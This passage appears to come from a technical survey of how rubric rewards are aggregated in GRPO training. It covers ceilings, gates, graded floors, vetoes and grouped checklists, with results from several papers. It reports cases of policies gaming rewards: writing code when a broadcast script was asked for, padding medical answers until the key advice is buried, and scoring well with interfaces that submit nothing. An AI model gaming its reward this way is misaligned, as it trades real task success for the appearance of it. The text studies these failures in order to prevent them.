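DoGBench's ceiling depends on importance, since failing any P0 criterion triggers it. *PsyInterviewee* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses ceilings that depend on severity. It presents an AI system that plays the patient in practice interviews for mental-health professionals. In each test interview, the simulated patient gives 25 answers, and a judge compares them with a written profile of the patient.

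Two of the scores combine graded penalties with ceilings. Clinical grounding covers whether the profile supports the patient's statements about symptoms and history. Specificity covers details that the profile doesn't support, such as dates, frequencies and amounts. The judge classifies an error as minor if it has limited clinical consequences, material if it changes important information about symptoms, history or treatment, and severe if it reverses a core fact about the patient's risk or clinical identity. For example, confusing the duration of a patient's low mood with that of another symptom, and saying six months instead of five, is a much smaller error than inventing a suicide plan.

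Each score starts at 5 and can't fall below 1:

S = max(1, 5 − P)

P is the sum of the weights of the most severe error in each answer, plus 0.2 for each additional answer that contains an error. For clinical grounding, the weights are 0.8 for a minor error, 1.8 for a material one and 3.0 for a severe one. For specificity, they are 0.8, 1.6 and 2.5. The ceilings also limit the score to 2.0 if there is a severe error and to 2.5 if two or more answers contain material errors.

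The penalties usually take the score that low before any ceiling applies. The table assumes that each error is in a different answer.

| Errors | Grounding, penalties only | Grounding, final | Specificity, penalties only | Specificity, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| One material | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Two material | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| One severe | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
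| One severe and one minor | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Four minor | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

For clinical grounding, a single severe error brings the score to 2.0 and two material errors bring it to 1.2, so neither ceiling can change this score. For specificity, the ceiling of 2.5 never changes the score either. The ceiling of 2.0 lowers it by half a point, but only when an interview has one severe error and no other answer with a specificity error. Specificity makes up 20% of the overall score for factual accuracy, so the overall score drops by 0.1 on a scale from 1 to 5.

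The drop from 4.2 to 4.0 after one minor specificity error comes from another ceiling, which doesn't depend on severity. To score above 4, an interview must have no specificity errors and at least three answers that are exactly as precise as the profile allows, covering at least two kinds of detail. A patient who makes no errors but says little that could test its precision therefore gets at most 4. This ceiling probably affected many results, since the new system's average specificity scores were 4.23 with one judge and 4.01 with the other.

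The lower limit of 1 affected clinical grounding scores more visibly. With DeepSeek as the judge, one competing system scored exactly 1 for all 30 patient profiles, and another averaged 1.007. The team used these scores only for evaluation. If they were used as rewards, the interviews within most groups from such a system would tie, giving GRPO no signal to favor the less inaccurate ones.

The severity ceilings also allow several minor errors to score lower than one severe error. Four minor grounding errors give a score of 1.2, while one severe error gives 2.0. A simulated patient that gets four small details wrong is therefore rated less accurate than one that reverses a core fact about suicide risk. No ceiling on severe errors could prevent this, because enough minor errors bring the score all the way down to 1, and the ceiling would have to be lower than that. The formula would first need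 to limit the total deduction for minor errors, just as a cap on optional requirements would have helped under Ant Group's penalty table.

### Ceilings in training software and training data

*AgentTune* (2026) describes software for training agents that use tools. One component limits any judge's score to 0.2 if the agent's answer shares no words with the documents it retrieved. An ordinary program makes this check, so a judge that scores a fluent invention highly can't override it. The check is crude because an invented answer can pass by repeating a term from the documents. The toolkit's language-model judge is mainly for evaluation, since calling one for every response would slow training too much for a small benefit.

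Score caps can influence a model without being part of a reinforcement learning reward. *Vision2Code* (Periasami, Wang and Dhingra, 2026) tests whether models can write code that reproduces an image, such as a chart or a circuit diagram. A judge scores four categories from 0 to 5, and the overall score is their weighted average, but a low score in either of the two most important categories caps it. For some kinds of image, errors that change the meaning also cap the score, such as a wrong connection in a diagram that otherwise looks right.

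The team used these scores mainly for evaluation but also to choose training examples from a model's own output. Fine-tuning on the chosen examples raised the average score of Qwen3.5-9B from 1.60 to 1.86. The exact ceiling matters less for this selection than in GRPO, because once a ceiling is below the selection threshold, it excludes every example it applies to, and lowering it further has no effect.

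### A reward for generated interfaces

*When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes the clearest use of ceilings in training. The policy, a version of Qwen3.5-4B, writes small interfaces for tasks such as changing a flight. Each interface shows the available options and collects the user's choices, which a second agent then uses to update a database.

The original reward combined four scores from 0 to 5:

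Q = (0.35 × function + 0.35 × completeness + 0.15 × implementation + 0.15 × task fit) / 5

"Function" measures whether the interface does what a successful reference interface does, and "completeness" measures whether it includes the necessary information and controls. If the code failed a basic check, for example because the page didn't load, the reward was zero.

This reward had two main faults. First, all basic failures scored zero, so a group made up only of such failures gave GRPO no signal. Second, an interface that looked convincing could score well even if its controls sent the wrong information or none at all.

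To find such cases, the team had a simulated user operate the interfaces and checked whether the database ended up exactly as intended. Doing this for every response during training was too expensive, so they ran it on a sample and treated a reward of at least 0.5 as a prediction of success. Claude Opus 5 then examined the wrong predictions, proposed changes to the reward and tested them by rescoring stored interfaces, so that any difference in the scores came from the new rules.

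The first revision introduced ceilings on the four scores:

| Fault | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| Empty page, or no working control | 0 on all four scores |
| No way to submit the user's choices | 1 on function and task fit |
| Missing required controls | 4, 3 or 2 on completeness, depending on how many |
| Wrong or missing values in the submission | 3 on function and task fit |
| Harmful invented facts | 2 on task fit |

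Similar caps on the score applied to faulty connections between controls and to contradictions of the evidence about the task. A separate rule lowered a 5 to 4.5 if the judge gave no support for that score.

These ceilings apply to parts of the score, so the other parts can still compensate. Suppose an interface has every control but no way to submit anything. If function and task fit are limited to 1 and the other two scores are 5, Q is 0.60 under the original weights, which is above the audit's threshold for predicting success even though the user can't complete the task. An interface that submits the wrong values could still score 0.80. The judge might lower the other scores too, but the ceilings listed here don't require it.

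The second revision kept the four scores and their weights but removed the explicit ceilings from the formula. The final reward instead checks for failures in a fixed order:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| No code to extract | 0 |
| Wrong format | 0.02 |
| Incomplete code | 0.05 |
| An icon that doesn't exist in the component library | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| The page doesn't load | 0.10 |
| The page loads but has very little content | 0.15 |
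| None of these | 0.20 + 0.80 × Q × A |

A is a multiplier between 0.5 and 1 that lowers the reward for badly labelled controls. Like the 0.4 multiplier in the recall example, it preserves the ranking of interfaces with the same labelling faults.

The ordered checks still act as ceilings. An interface with a nonexistent icon gets at most 0.10, however good the rest is. This satisfies the condition for a safe ceiling, because every interface that passes the checks gets at least 0.20. The different values below 0.20 also distinguish between kinds of failure, which the original zero did not.

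However, the checks cover only faults that a program can detect. The revised judging instructions still emphasise working controls and correct submissions, but the formula no longer caps the reward when these are missing. The interface with no way to submit would receive a reward of 0.68 if the judge gave it the same four scores as before and it had no labelling faults.

The paper says that the remaining mismatches between rewards and outcomes guided the second revision. Some successful interfaces had low rewards and some failures had high ones, so the team did not simply make every rule stricter. The paper doesn't attribute any mismatch to a particular ceiling, so the exact reason for removing the ceilings is unclear.

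The team trained three policies from the same starting point, one with each reward, using groups of eight. Before this training, 27.67% of attempts left the database exactly as intended. After training with the final reward, 36.00% did, a higher share than with either earlier version. The second revision changed the judging instructions, the treatment of failed pages and the labelling penalties as well as the ceilings, so the comparison can't show how much each change helped.

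## No reward after an essential failure: training on questions about images

A gate caps the reward at zero if a response fails an essential requirement, however good the rest is. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, from the Chinese technology company Huawei, uses a gate to train a model that answers questions about images, such as which book on a price list is cheapest. These questions usually have a single correct answer, but the researchers also wanted to reward the observations and reasoning that lead to it.

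### How the gate works

Several language models draft a rubric for each question, and a further step merges the drafts. Every criterion is either essential or additional and has a weight from 1 to 3. Essential criteria cover the core information the question asks for, while additional ones cover supporting facts and intermediate steps. For about 60% of the criteria, the judge only extracts the relevant value from the response, and a program compares it with the correct value. The judge scores each of the remaining criteria 0, 0.5 or 1.

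The reward is the weighted sum of the scores, multiplied by two masks that are each 0 or 1:

R = C × F × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ)

The content mask, C, is 0 if the response scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or at least 0.5 but below 1 on two or more of them. The format mask, F, is 0 if the response repeats itself in a loop or mixes languages. Responses over the length limit also get zero.

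Because of the rule about partly met criteria, a second small fault lowers the reward far more than the first. Suppose a recall notice names only eleven of the twelve affected batches, which earns half marks on that criterion, but is otherwise perfect. It gets 17.5 of the 20 points. If its stop-use warning is also vague and earns half marks, the weighted sum is 15, but the gate reduces the reward to zero.

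### Rescaling scores within a group

The programs that compare text or locations in an image give graded scores, which can bunch together. A transcription with ten mistakes can score above 0.9, barely less than one with a single mistake. To separate such responses, the team stretches the scores on each criterion within the group before applying the gate. The new range depends on where the group's scores lie in relation to a threshold:

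| Scores in the group | Lowest becomes | Highest becomes |
|---|---|---|
| All above the threshold | 0.5 | 1 |
| On both sides of it | 0 | 1 |
| All below the threshold | 0 | 0.5 |

The other scores keep their relative positions in between. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99 become 0.5, 0.75 and 1, while scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 become 0, 0.25 and 0.5. Without the upper limit of 0.5, stretching would give full marks to the best response in a group where every response fails.

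The safeguard still lets the best failure in that group through if it fully meets the other essential criteria, because the gate treats a score of 0.5 as partly met. Stretching can also penalize good responses. If a question has two essential transcriptions, a response that scores 0.98 on both gets zero whenever another response in its group scores 0.99 on both, because its stretched scores are below 1 and count as partly met. Neither problem affects the judge's own scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, which this threshold doesn't change.

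### Gains over rewarding the answer alone

The team trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that takes images and text as input, on three public sets of questions. They used GRPO with eight responses per question and either the rubric reward or a reward for the final answer alone. The scores below are averages over 15 benchmarks. The original model averaged 73.5.

| Training questions | Answer-only reward | Rubric reward | Difference |
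|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 | +1.3 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 | +1.7 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 | +0.8 |

The answer-only reward already produced most of the improvement over the original model. The benefit of adding rubrics also varied between benchmarks. With the OpenMMR questions, the rubric reward scored 74.3 on one mathematics benchmark, against 67.3 for the answer-only reward. With DeepVision, it scored 76.4 on another, against 80.0. For each run, the team reported the best of ten saved versions, chosen by the same 15-benchmark average, so all the trained models' scores are probably slightly high. (The team's discussion calls the OpenMMR gain the smallest and blames visual puzzles. The smallest gain is actually on DeepVision, the set that their setup describes as containing puzzles, so they probably confused the two names.)

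We can't tell from this experiment how much the gate contributed, because the rubric reward added extra criteria, partial credit, stretched scores and the gate all at once. The team did not train with the same rubrics and no gate. Their ablations, which remove one component at a time, cover only the judge's design, which a later section discusses.

### The recall notices under a gate

Applying the gate to the importance-weighted scores gives these results:

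| Answer | Weighted score | Reward with gate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0 | −1.00 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.85 | +1.06 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.80 | +0.94 |
| D | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 |

Both safe notices gain probability and both unsafe ones lose it. In other groups, a safe notice can fall below the average if most of the others score higher. A failing notice scores zero, so it falls below the average whenever at least one notice passes and makes the average positive, whatever the weights.

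The drawback is that A gets no credit for naming the affected batches, which D omits. The two zeros also widen the spread of rewards, which shrinks the gap between the advantages of B and C to 0.12, about half the gap under a ceiling of 0.4.

### When every response fails

If no response in the group passes, every reward is zero and the policy learns nothing. In a group of one A and fifteen Ds, the policy gets no signal that naming the batches is an improvement.

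How often this happens depends on how often the policy meets every essential requirement. If 20% of its responses do, 17% of groups of eight contain no success. If only 5% do, the figure is 66%. Because the gate depends only on the essential requirements, it wastes fewer groups than an all-or-nothing reward on the same rubric, particularly if the rubric's author keeps the essential list short.

Capable models can often score zero on benchmarks that use gates. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four commercial models on 50 banking tasks, such as reconciling accounts and making approved payments, with eight attempts per model at each task. An attempt scores zero if it fails a mandatory requirement. Of the 1,600 attempts, 812 scored zero, 658 earned full marks and only 130 fell in between.

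On one task, all 32 attempts failed the same check of how much money was available to pay suppliers. In one attempt that Rupawalla traced, the agent found the amount already borrowed but left it out of the calculation. If these scores were GRPO rewards, none of the four models would learn anything from its eight attempts, even if some attempts came much closer than others.

*KWBench*, the benchmark of professional work, has a similar gate. The best of its 16 models met every mandatory requirement on only 27.9% of tasks, and when models scored zero on a task, they still met about half of the other criteria. The benchmark gives no credit for meeting those other criteria because polished work on the wrong problem can mislead the person who relies on it. One task asks for a performance improvement plan for an engineer who has sued an employer before. If the plan includes even one goal based on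 colleagues' feedback, the engineer could later argue in court that the colleagues were biased, which would undermine the whole document. A zero makes sense for judging such a plan, but as a training reward it would not show which failed plans came closest.

Filtering the prompts can reduce the number of wasted groups. Before training, the Huawei team sampled eight responses to each question and kept the question only if at least one response got no credit on an essential criterion. This cut ViRL from 38,870 questions to 9,551, and the original model's average rubric score fell from 0.82 on the full set to 0.42 on the filtered one. The filter removes only questions that the policy always passes, so the set still includes questions that it always fails, on which a gate gives no signal. Also requiring at least one success would remove these, but it would discard questions that the policy might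 manage later in training.

### A small reward for partial success

Another solution is a graded floor, which gives failing responses small rewards according to how much they got right. As the previous section explained, any rule that ranks A above D can reinforce A if the group contains enough Ds. But the author knows the group size in advance and can make the floor small enough to prevent this.

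In a group of G responses, the hardest case is one acceptable response with the lowest possible score, a, one failure with the highest floor reward, f, and zeros for all the others. The average is (a + f)/G, and the failure stays below it if

f < a / (G − 1)

For the recall rubric, a is 0.50, so the floor must stay below 0.071 in groups of eight and 0.033 in groups of sixteen. Suppose A gets 0.03 and D gets 0. The advantages in the original group of four barely change. But in a group of one A and fifteen Ds, A's advantage is +3.87, so the policy learns to name the batches. The floor reinforces an unsafe notice only when the group contains no safe one. When every response fails, the rewards are nearly tied, so a single wrong verdict can also have a large effect.

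The final reward in *When Interfaces Speak* has a similar but higher floor. Successes receive at least 0.20, so for groups of eight the limit on a failure's reward would be about 0.029, but failures can receive up to 0.15. Training with that reward can therefore reinforce a page that loads almost empty, even when another page in the group works.

### Softening the gate when the judge is uncertain

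A gate makes the reward depend heavily on a few verdicts, so it may work badly with an unreliable judge. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same judge to compare a gate, a weighted sum and the paper's own softer method, GEAR. The gate applies to individual criteria instead of the whole reward. For example, a response shouldn't earn points for using evidence well if its facts are wrong, so the gate removes those points when the factual criterion fails. The method maps such dependencies for each rubric before training.

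GEAR treats the judge's scores as probabilities. If a criterion has a score of p, and the criterion it depends on is met with probability q, the adjusted score is

p × (q + (1 − q)λ)

where λ is the share of the credit that survives when the prerequisite fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion doesn't apply at all without the other. Suppose p is 0.9 and the prerequisite is strong. As q rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the adjusted score rises from 0.47 to 0.61. A gate with a cut-off at 0.5 would jump from 0 to 0.9, and a weighted sum would give 0.9 both times.

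The team trained two small models with GRPO and averaged their scores over three benchmarks, which cover medical conversations, writing and legal reasoning. Each result comes from three training runs.

| Aggregation | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The gate came last on every benchmark with both models, and the order was the same when Lv and colleagues used each benchmark's own grading procedure. They suggest that a gate throws away valid partial credit when the judge's scores are noisy.

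However, the gate they tested was unusually strict. Even when the judge found both a criterion and its prerequisite met, the gate kept on average only 19% of the criterion's score. A gate that depended only on that prerequisite would have kept the full score, so other prerequisites or a higher cut-off must have removed the rest. The medical rubrics had about eleven criteria and eleven dependencies each, which gave the gate many chances to remove credit. The results are a reason to avoid gating many uncertain criteria, but they are less relevant to a recall rubric with two clear essentials.

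Rewriting the rubric can also solve part of the problem. When the team wrote each prerequisite into the criterion that depended on it and kept the weighted sum, the average across both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR.

### Vetoes against reward hacking

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested a veto more directly. They begin with a simple checklist and add requirements during training when the policy exploits the existing ones. To detect this, the judge compares the highest-scoring response in each group with a reference response by GPT-4.1. In one case, the user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the checklist required only "a script", and the policy wrote computer code. The judge then added a requirement that the script be for a broadcast. A response that violates any added requirement gets zero.

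To measure the veto's effect, the team also trained a version that counted the added requirements in the average like any others, so the policy could make up for violating one by meeting others. The model trained with the veto scored 5.3 on Arena-Hard, a test of general ability, and 82.9 on InfoBench, a test of instruction following, compared with 3.4 and 80.8 without it.

The benefit depended on adding the right requirements. When the judge had no reference response, people agreed with only 67.1% of its decisions about whether the policy was exploiting the checklist, compared with 99.1% when it had one. The model trained without the reference scored 77.4 on InfoBench, worse than the 81.2 from the original checklist. A veto may have helped in this experiment, unlike the gate in the GEAR comparison, because it applied only to a few specific forms of cheating.

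Li and colleagues name two earlier methods with similar vetoes, AdvancedIF's all-or-nothing reward and *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025).

Vetoes can also apply to invented details. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a smaller model on questions about images, using the same four categories of criteria as Gunjal and colleagues. If the judge confirms a pitfall, such as claiming to see an object that isn't there, the response loses its credit for the answer and the other criteria. A response that misses an essential criterion loses only that criterion's share of the credit, even though such a response is useless according to the instructions for writing the rubrics.

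Their training method also avoids some of the signal loss that gates cause. It computes a separate advantage for each criterion and adds these together according to their weights, rather than combining the verdicts first. If all responses get the same verdict on one criterion, that criterion contributes nothing, but the others still can. In a group of one A and fifteen Ds, A would therefore get credit for naming the batches. For the original four notices, ignoring the separate reward for a correct answer, the advantages would be +0.09, +0.26, +0.14 and −0.49. A's advantage is slightly positive, so the rubric would need a pitfall for the missing warning.

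Tian and colleagues report an average score on a set of general and academic benchmarks of 66.25 with a reward for the answer alone, 67.74 with a combined rubric reward and 68.04 with separate advantages. The separate advantages also applied only to the part of the response leading up to the relevant evidence, so either change could explain the gain from 67.74 to 68.04. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the veto.

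### A gate on each reasoning step

*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) gated individual steps of a model's reasoning and found no benefit. Each step gets seven scores between 0 and 1, including one for logic and one for factual support. If both of these are at least 0.5, the step's reward is a weighted average of all seven. Otherwise, the reward is the lower of the two, so it still varies among steps that fail.

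They trained a 3-billion-parameter model once with each reward. On unseen questions, the model trained with the gated reward was no more accurate than the one trained with ordinary GRPO. In a shorter experiment with 100 test questions, the model answered 19 correctly after training with the gated reward and 18 after ordinary GRPO. Training with versions that each left out one of the seven scores led to between 18 and 20 correct answers.

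The gate was unlikely to have much effect, though. A correct final answer added 3 points to the reward, while the average over all the steps could add at most 1. The main runs also used groups of two, where GRPO turns any difference in reward, whatever its size, into advantages of +1 and −1.

The rule can rank a failing step above a passing one. A step with 0.5 for both logic and factual support and zero on the other five scores passes the gate but gets only 0.20. A step with 0.9 for logic and 0.49 for factual support fails the gate but gets 0.49.

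### Rejecting whole groups

*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses the rubric to decide which groups of responses to train on, rather than as part of the reward. The reward measures how likely the model is to produce a reference answer after its own reasoning. A group of poor responses can still differ on this measure, and GRPO would then reinforce the best of them. Without the rubric filter, a model trained to revise paragraphs from scientific papers sometimes stopped making any revisions while still earning high rewards.

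To prevent this, a group has to pass two tests. At least one response must meet each rubric item, and every response in the top quarter by reward must meet at least 60% of the items. If the group fails either test, training skips it but returns to the prompt later.

With this gate, the trained model's revisions won 61.6% of comparisons with the original model's, up from 57.8% without it. On medical questions, the figure rose from 54.2% to 56.1%, while scores for reviewing legal contracts hardly changed. The gate rejected 19.6% of the groups for paragraph revision and 10.4% for medical questions, and both rates fell during training.

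The team also tried adding the rubric scores to the reward instead of using them as a gate. Results were worse on both the revision and medical tasks, and the policy again stopped revising paragraphs. Xu and colleagues explain that responses with no real content could still earn enough reward to influence training, whereas the gate would have rejected their groups.

Rejecting groups protects less against individual unsafe responses than setting their rewards to zero. Suppose the rubric contains only the two essential requirements for the recall notice, and the group is A to D. At least one notice meets each requirement, so the group passes the first test. The second test requires the top quarter of the group, here a single notice, to meet both requirements. If the separate reward ranks A first, the group fails this test and training skips it, so A is not reinforced, but the policy isn't pushed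 away from it either. If the reward ranks B first and A second, the group passes, and A can still get a positive advantage.

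## Requirements that must hold together: training on clinical advice

To use a gate, someone must decide beforehand which requirements are essential. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) describes an alternative, ProRubric ("protocol-level rubrics"), which sorts a checklist into a few groups and gives credit for a group only when every requirement in it is met. The team developed it after rewarding a model with an ordinary weighted sum raised its checklist score but made its medical advice worse.

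In the main experiments, the team trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps, using groups of eight responses and three runs per reward. The questions and checklists came from the medical part of the dataset that *RubricHub* (2026) introduced, where medical questions average over 30 criteria each. A small model, Doubao-mini, was the judge during training.

### Two scores for the same answer

The team scored every trained model on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. The coverage score uses criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation, so it rewards a wide range of specific content. The appropriateness score uses a separate set of 34 general criteria that physicians had agreed on. These test whether an answer makes the right decision for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly. Neither set appeared in training, but the coverage criteria closely resemble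 the training checklists.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both. On cases that physicians had also graded, its agreement with them was 0.62, compared with 0.65 among the physicians themselves, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Its agreement was lowest on criteria about complex responses, at 0.45, compared with 0.57 among the physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases, and on 25.8% of those about emergency referrals.

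Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Random disagreement can't easily produce a 28-point fall across thousands of cases. A judge that consistently marked down long answers could, since the answers had grown from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. In repeat runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 23.8, with most of the drop, to 35.9, in the first 50 steps.

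One test prompt says only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that prompt. One requires a referral that isn't so wordy or indirect that it distracts the parent from seeking care. The other requires the model to find out the facts that decide whether the baby needs emergency care, or else to give advice for each likely situation. Sometimes the model included the key advice but buried it. In another reply, the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters.

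The team also had two judges compare pairs of answers without a rubric. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer 66% of the time, and GPT-5.6-luna, from a different model family, did so 94% of the time.

Length helps explain why coverage rose anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria, so OpenAI now deducts 2.99 points from a HealthBench score for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, but only 0.20 for the consensus criteria. OpenAI estimated these rates by running its own models at different levels of verbosity, so they may not fit a small model that writes very long answers. Still, at the 2.99-point rate, about 920 extra characters would account for the whole gain in coverage, and the trained model added about 8,700.

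### What an easy criterion earns

The team's explanation starts from compensation. Let pᵢ be the probability that the policy meets criterion i, and W the total weight. With a weighted sum, the expected reward is

E[R] = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) / W

An increase in pᵢ always raises the reward by wᵢ/W times its size, regardless of how hard the criterion is or how bad the rest of the answer is. Deciding correctly whether someone needs an ambulance takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, while reminding them to drink water takes almost none. If both criteria carry the same weight, the policy gains reward faster by adding reminders. The team presents this as an argument about the reward and doesn't claim to prove that GRPO must produce this behavior.

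The argument explains why a policy would learn the easy criteria first. It doesn't fully explain why the advice got worse, because an answer that met every criterion would still earn the highest reward. A full explanation also requires that the extra material harm the answer without lowering the reward.

The team checked this before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescoring them out of 100. Naming a checklist item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and adding relevant but unrequested information raised it by 22.7. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Both changes are about the size of the judge's noise, since paraphrasing an answer without changing its meaning raised the reward by 1.1. If the effects are additive, an answer that loses its key advice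 but names one more checklist item would score more than six points higher.

### From thirty criteria to a few groups

ProRubric rewrites each checklist once, before training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reads the question and its criteria and sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of handling the case, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. It then turns each group into a paragraph describing what a good answer achieves at that stage. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which names something that makes the whole group fail regardless of what else the answer contains. A program checks that every criterion belongs to exactly one group.

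A group's weight is the sum of its members' weights, ignoring minus signs. With Wₖ for the weight of group k, the reward is

R = (W₁g₁ + W₂g₂ + … + W_K g_K) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_K)

where gₖ is 1 if all the group's criteria hold and 0 otherwise. If a criterion describes a fault, it holds when the fault is absent. During training, the judge reads the rewritten paragraphs and gives one yes-or-no verdict on each.

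One training question comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria become four groups:

| Group | Weight | What makes the group fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing an emergency | 59 | Not advising urgent care, not telling the patient to avoid food and drink, or making the case seem non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | Giving only harmless explanations, not explaining how the two pains could be linked, or stating a definite diagnosis |
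| Expected tests | 36 | Not outlining the examination and tests, or omitting CT scans of both areas |
| Clear communication | 20 | Unexplained jargon, or no closing summary of the safety message |

Meeting one criterion can't make up for missing another in the same group, but doing well in one group can still make up for failing another. An answer that fails to recognize the emergency loses 59 of 233 points, so it can still score 0.75. The possible causes count twice as much as the emergency because they had more total weight in the original checklist, not because anyone decided that listing causes matters more than sending the patient to hospital.

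Grouping changes what the policy gains from meeting a criterion. If the policy meets the criteria independently, the probability that a group holds is the product of its members' probabilities. An increase in pᵢ is then worth its size multiplied by

(Wₖ / W) × (the product of pⱼ for the other criteria in the group)

Suppose a group has eight equally weighted criteria. If the policy meets each of the other seven half the time, improving on the eighth earns one-sixteenth of what it would under a weighted sum. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, the same improvement earns 3.8 times what it would under a weighted sum. The reward therefore favors completing a nearly complete group over meeting criteria scattered across groups. The drawback is that improving on a critical requirement also earns very little while the policy still fails most of its group.

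The edited answers show both effects. When the team grouped the original criteria without rewriting them, naming an item no longer raised the score (the change was −0.3). With ProRubric's paragraphs, it raised the score by 2.2, which isn't clearly different from zero. But deleting the key advice lowered the score by only 0.8 under simple grouping and 2.2 under ProRubric, probably because many of the groups had already failed and the deletion couldn't lower their scores further.

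Failure clauses penalize faults that no criterion mentions, which might include a needless test or a delay in recommending urgent care. Grouping can't penalize what isn't on the checklist. With ProRubric, a needless test lowered the reward by 5.8 points, compared with 1.4 for grouping alone. A longer answer can make up for an ordinary deduction, but nothing else in the group can restore credit lost to a failure clause.

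### The recall notices in three groups

The items in the recall rubric fall into three groups: safety (the stop-use warning and the batches), help (the refund instructions and the contact number) and presentation (the four optional items).

| Answer | Safety (10) | Help (6) | Presentation (4) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | failed | met | met | 0.50 | −0.58 |
| B | met | met | failed | 0.80 | +1.73 |
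| C | met | failed | failed | 0.50 | −0.58 |
| D | failed | met | met | 0.50 | −0.58 |

B clearly ranks first, but C, the other safe notice, ties with the two unsafe ones. C gets no credit for its contact number, greeting, date or length, because each belongs to a group of requirements that C doesn't fully meet. If B were not sampled, the other three notices would tie and the policy would learn nothing from them, whereas a weighted sum would rank C first.

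Part of this is easy to fix by raising the safety group's weight from 10 to 11. Safety currently weighs as much as the other two groups together, so the change puts C at 0.52 and A and D at 0.48. But no group weights can separate A from D, because both fail safety and pass everything else. The judge's verdicts don't record that A names the batches, so the formula can't take it into account.

Lv and colleagues' dependency map avoids some of this loss because it reduces credit in only one direction. A contact number is useful without refund instructions, so C would keep the points for the number. ProRubric doesn't require a map, but it treats every criterion in a group as a condition for all the others.

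### Part of the loss recovered

The table gives average results for the 4B model in medicine. "Grouping only" keeps the original wording of every criterion, and "single rating" is Gunjal and colleagues' implicit aggregation.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
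| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Grouping only | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Single rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with one group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

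ProRubric beat the weighted sum on both measures. Its reply about the baby's fever was about half as long, at 5,277 characters, and met both criteria. With the 8B model, ProRubric scored 45.8 for appropriateness, compared with 29.5 for the weighted sum.

That is still a large loss compared with no training. ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points that the 4B model had lost with the weighted sum. The 8B model had scored 62.5 before training. The team attributes the remaining loss to the sum across groups, which still rewards adding material. Judging without a rubric, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answers to ProRubric's in 80% of decided pairs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them in 33%.

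The team regards the result as a better trade-off because the untrained model's cautious answers miss most of the coverage criteria. But low coverage is weak evidence of a bad answer. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), physicians wrote answers to 285 clinical cases, each with 30 criteria, and other physicians graded them. The answers met 10.2 criteria on average, or 34%. Those cases came from a different benchmark, which had excluded easier ones, but they show that a doctor's answer can miss most of a long checklist.

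The results also give little support to the idea that requirements must hold together strictly. ProRubric with partial credit, in which the judge scores each group from 0 to 3, did about as well as ProRubric with yes-or-no verdicts. So did the single rating, which uses no groups and slightly outscored ProRubric with the 8B model, 47.6 to 45.8. The team therefore doesn't claim that strict conjunction is better. None of these rewards gives separate points for individual criteria. Merging all the criteria into one yes-or-no group also worked for appropriateness, but coverage was lower, and rewards were identical within 63% to 66% of the GRPO groups.

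Supervised training did even better in medicine. The team fine-tuned the same model on RubricHub's example answers, each the highest-scoring of six on the rubric, and it reached 66.3 for appropriateness with about the same coverage as ProRubric. So the data did harm only when the checklist was used as a reward. But the fine-tuned model lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, while ProRubric lost 0.1.

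### Tripling the weight of critical criteria

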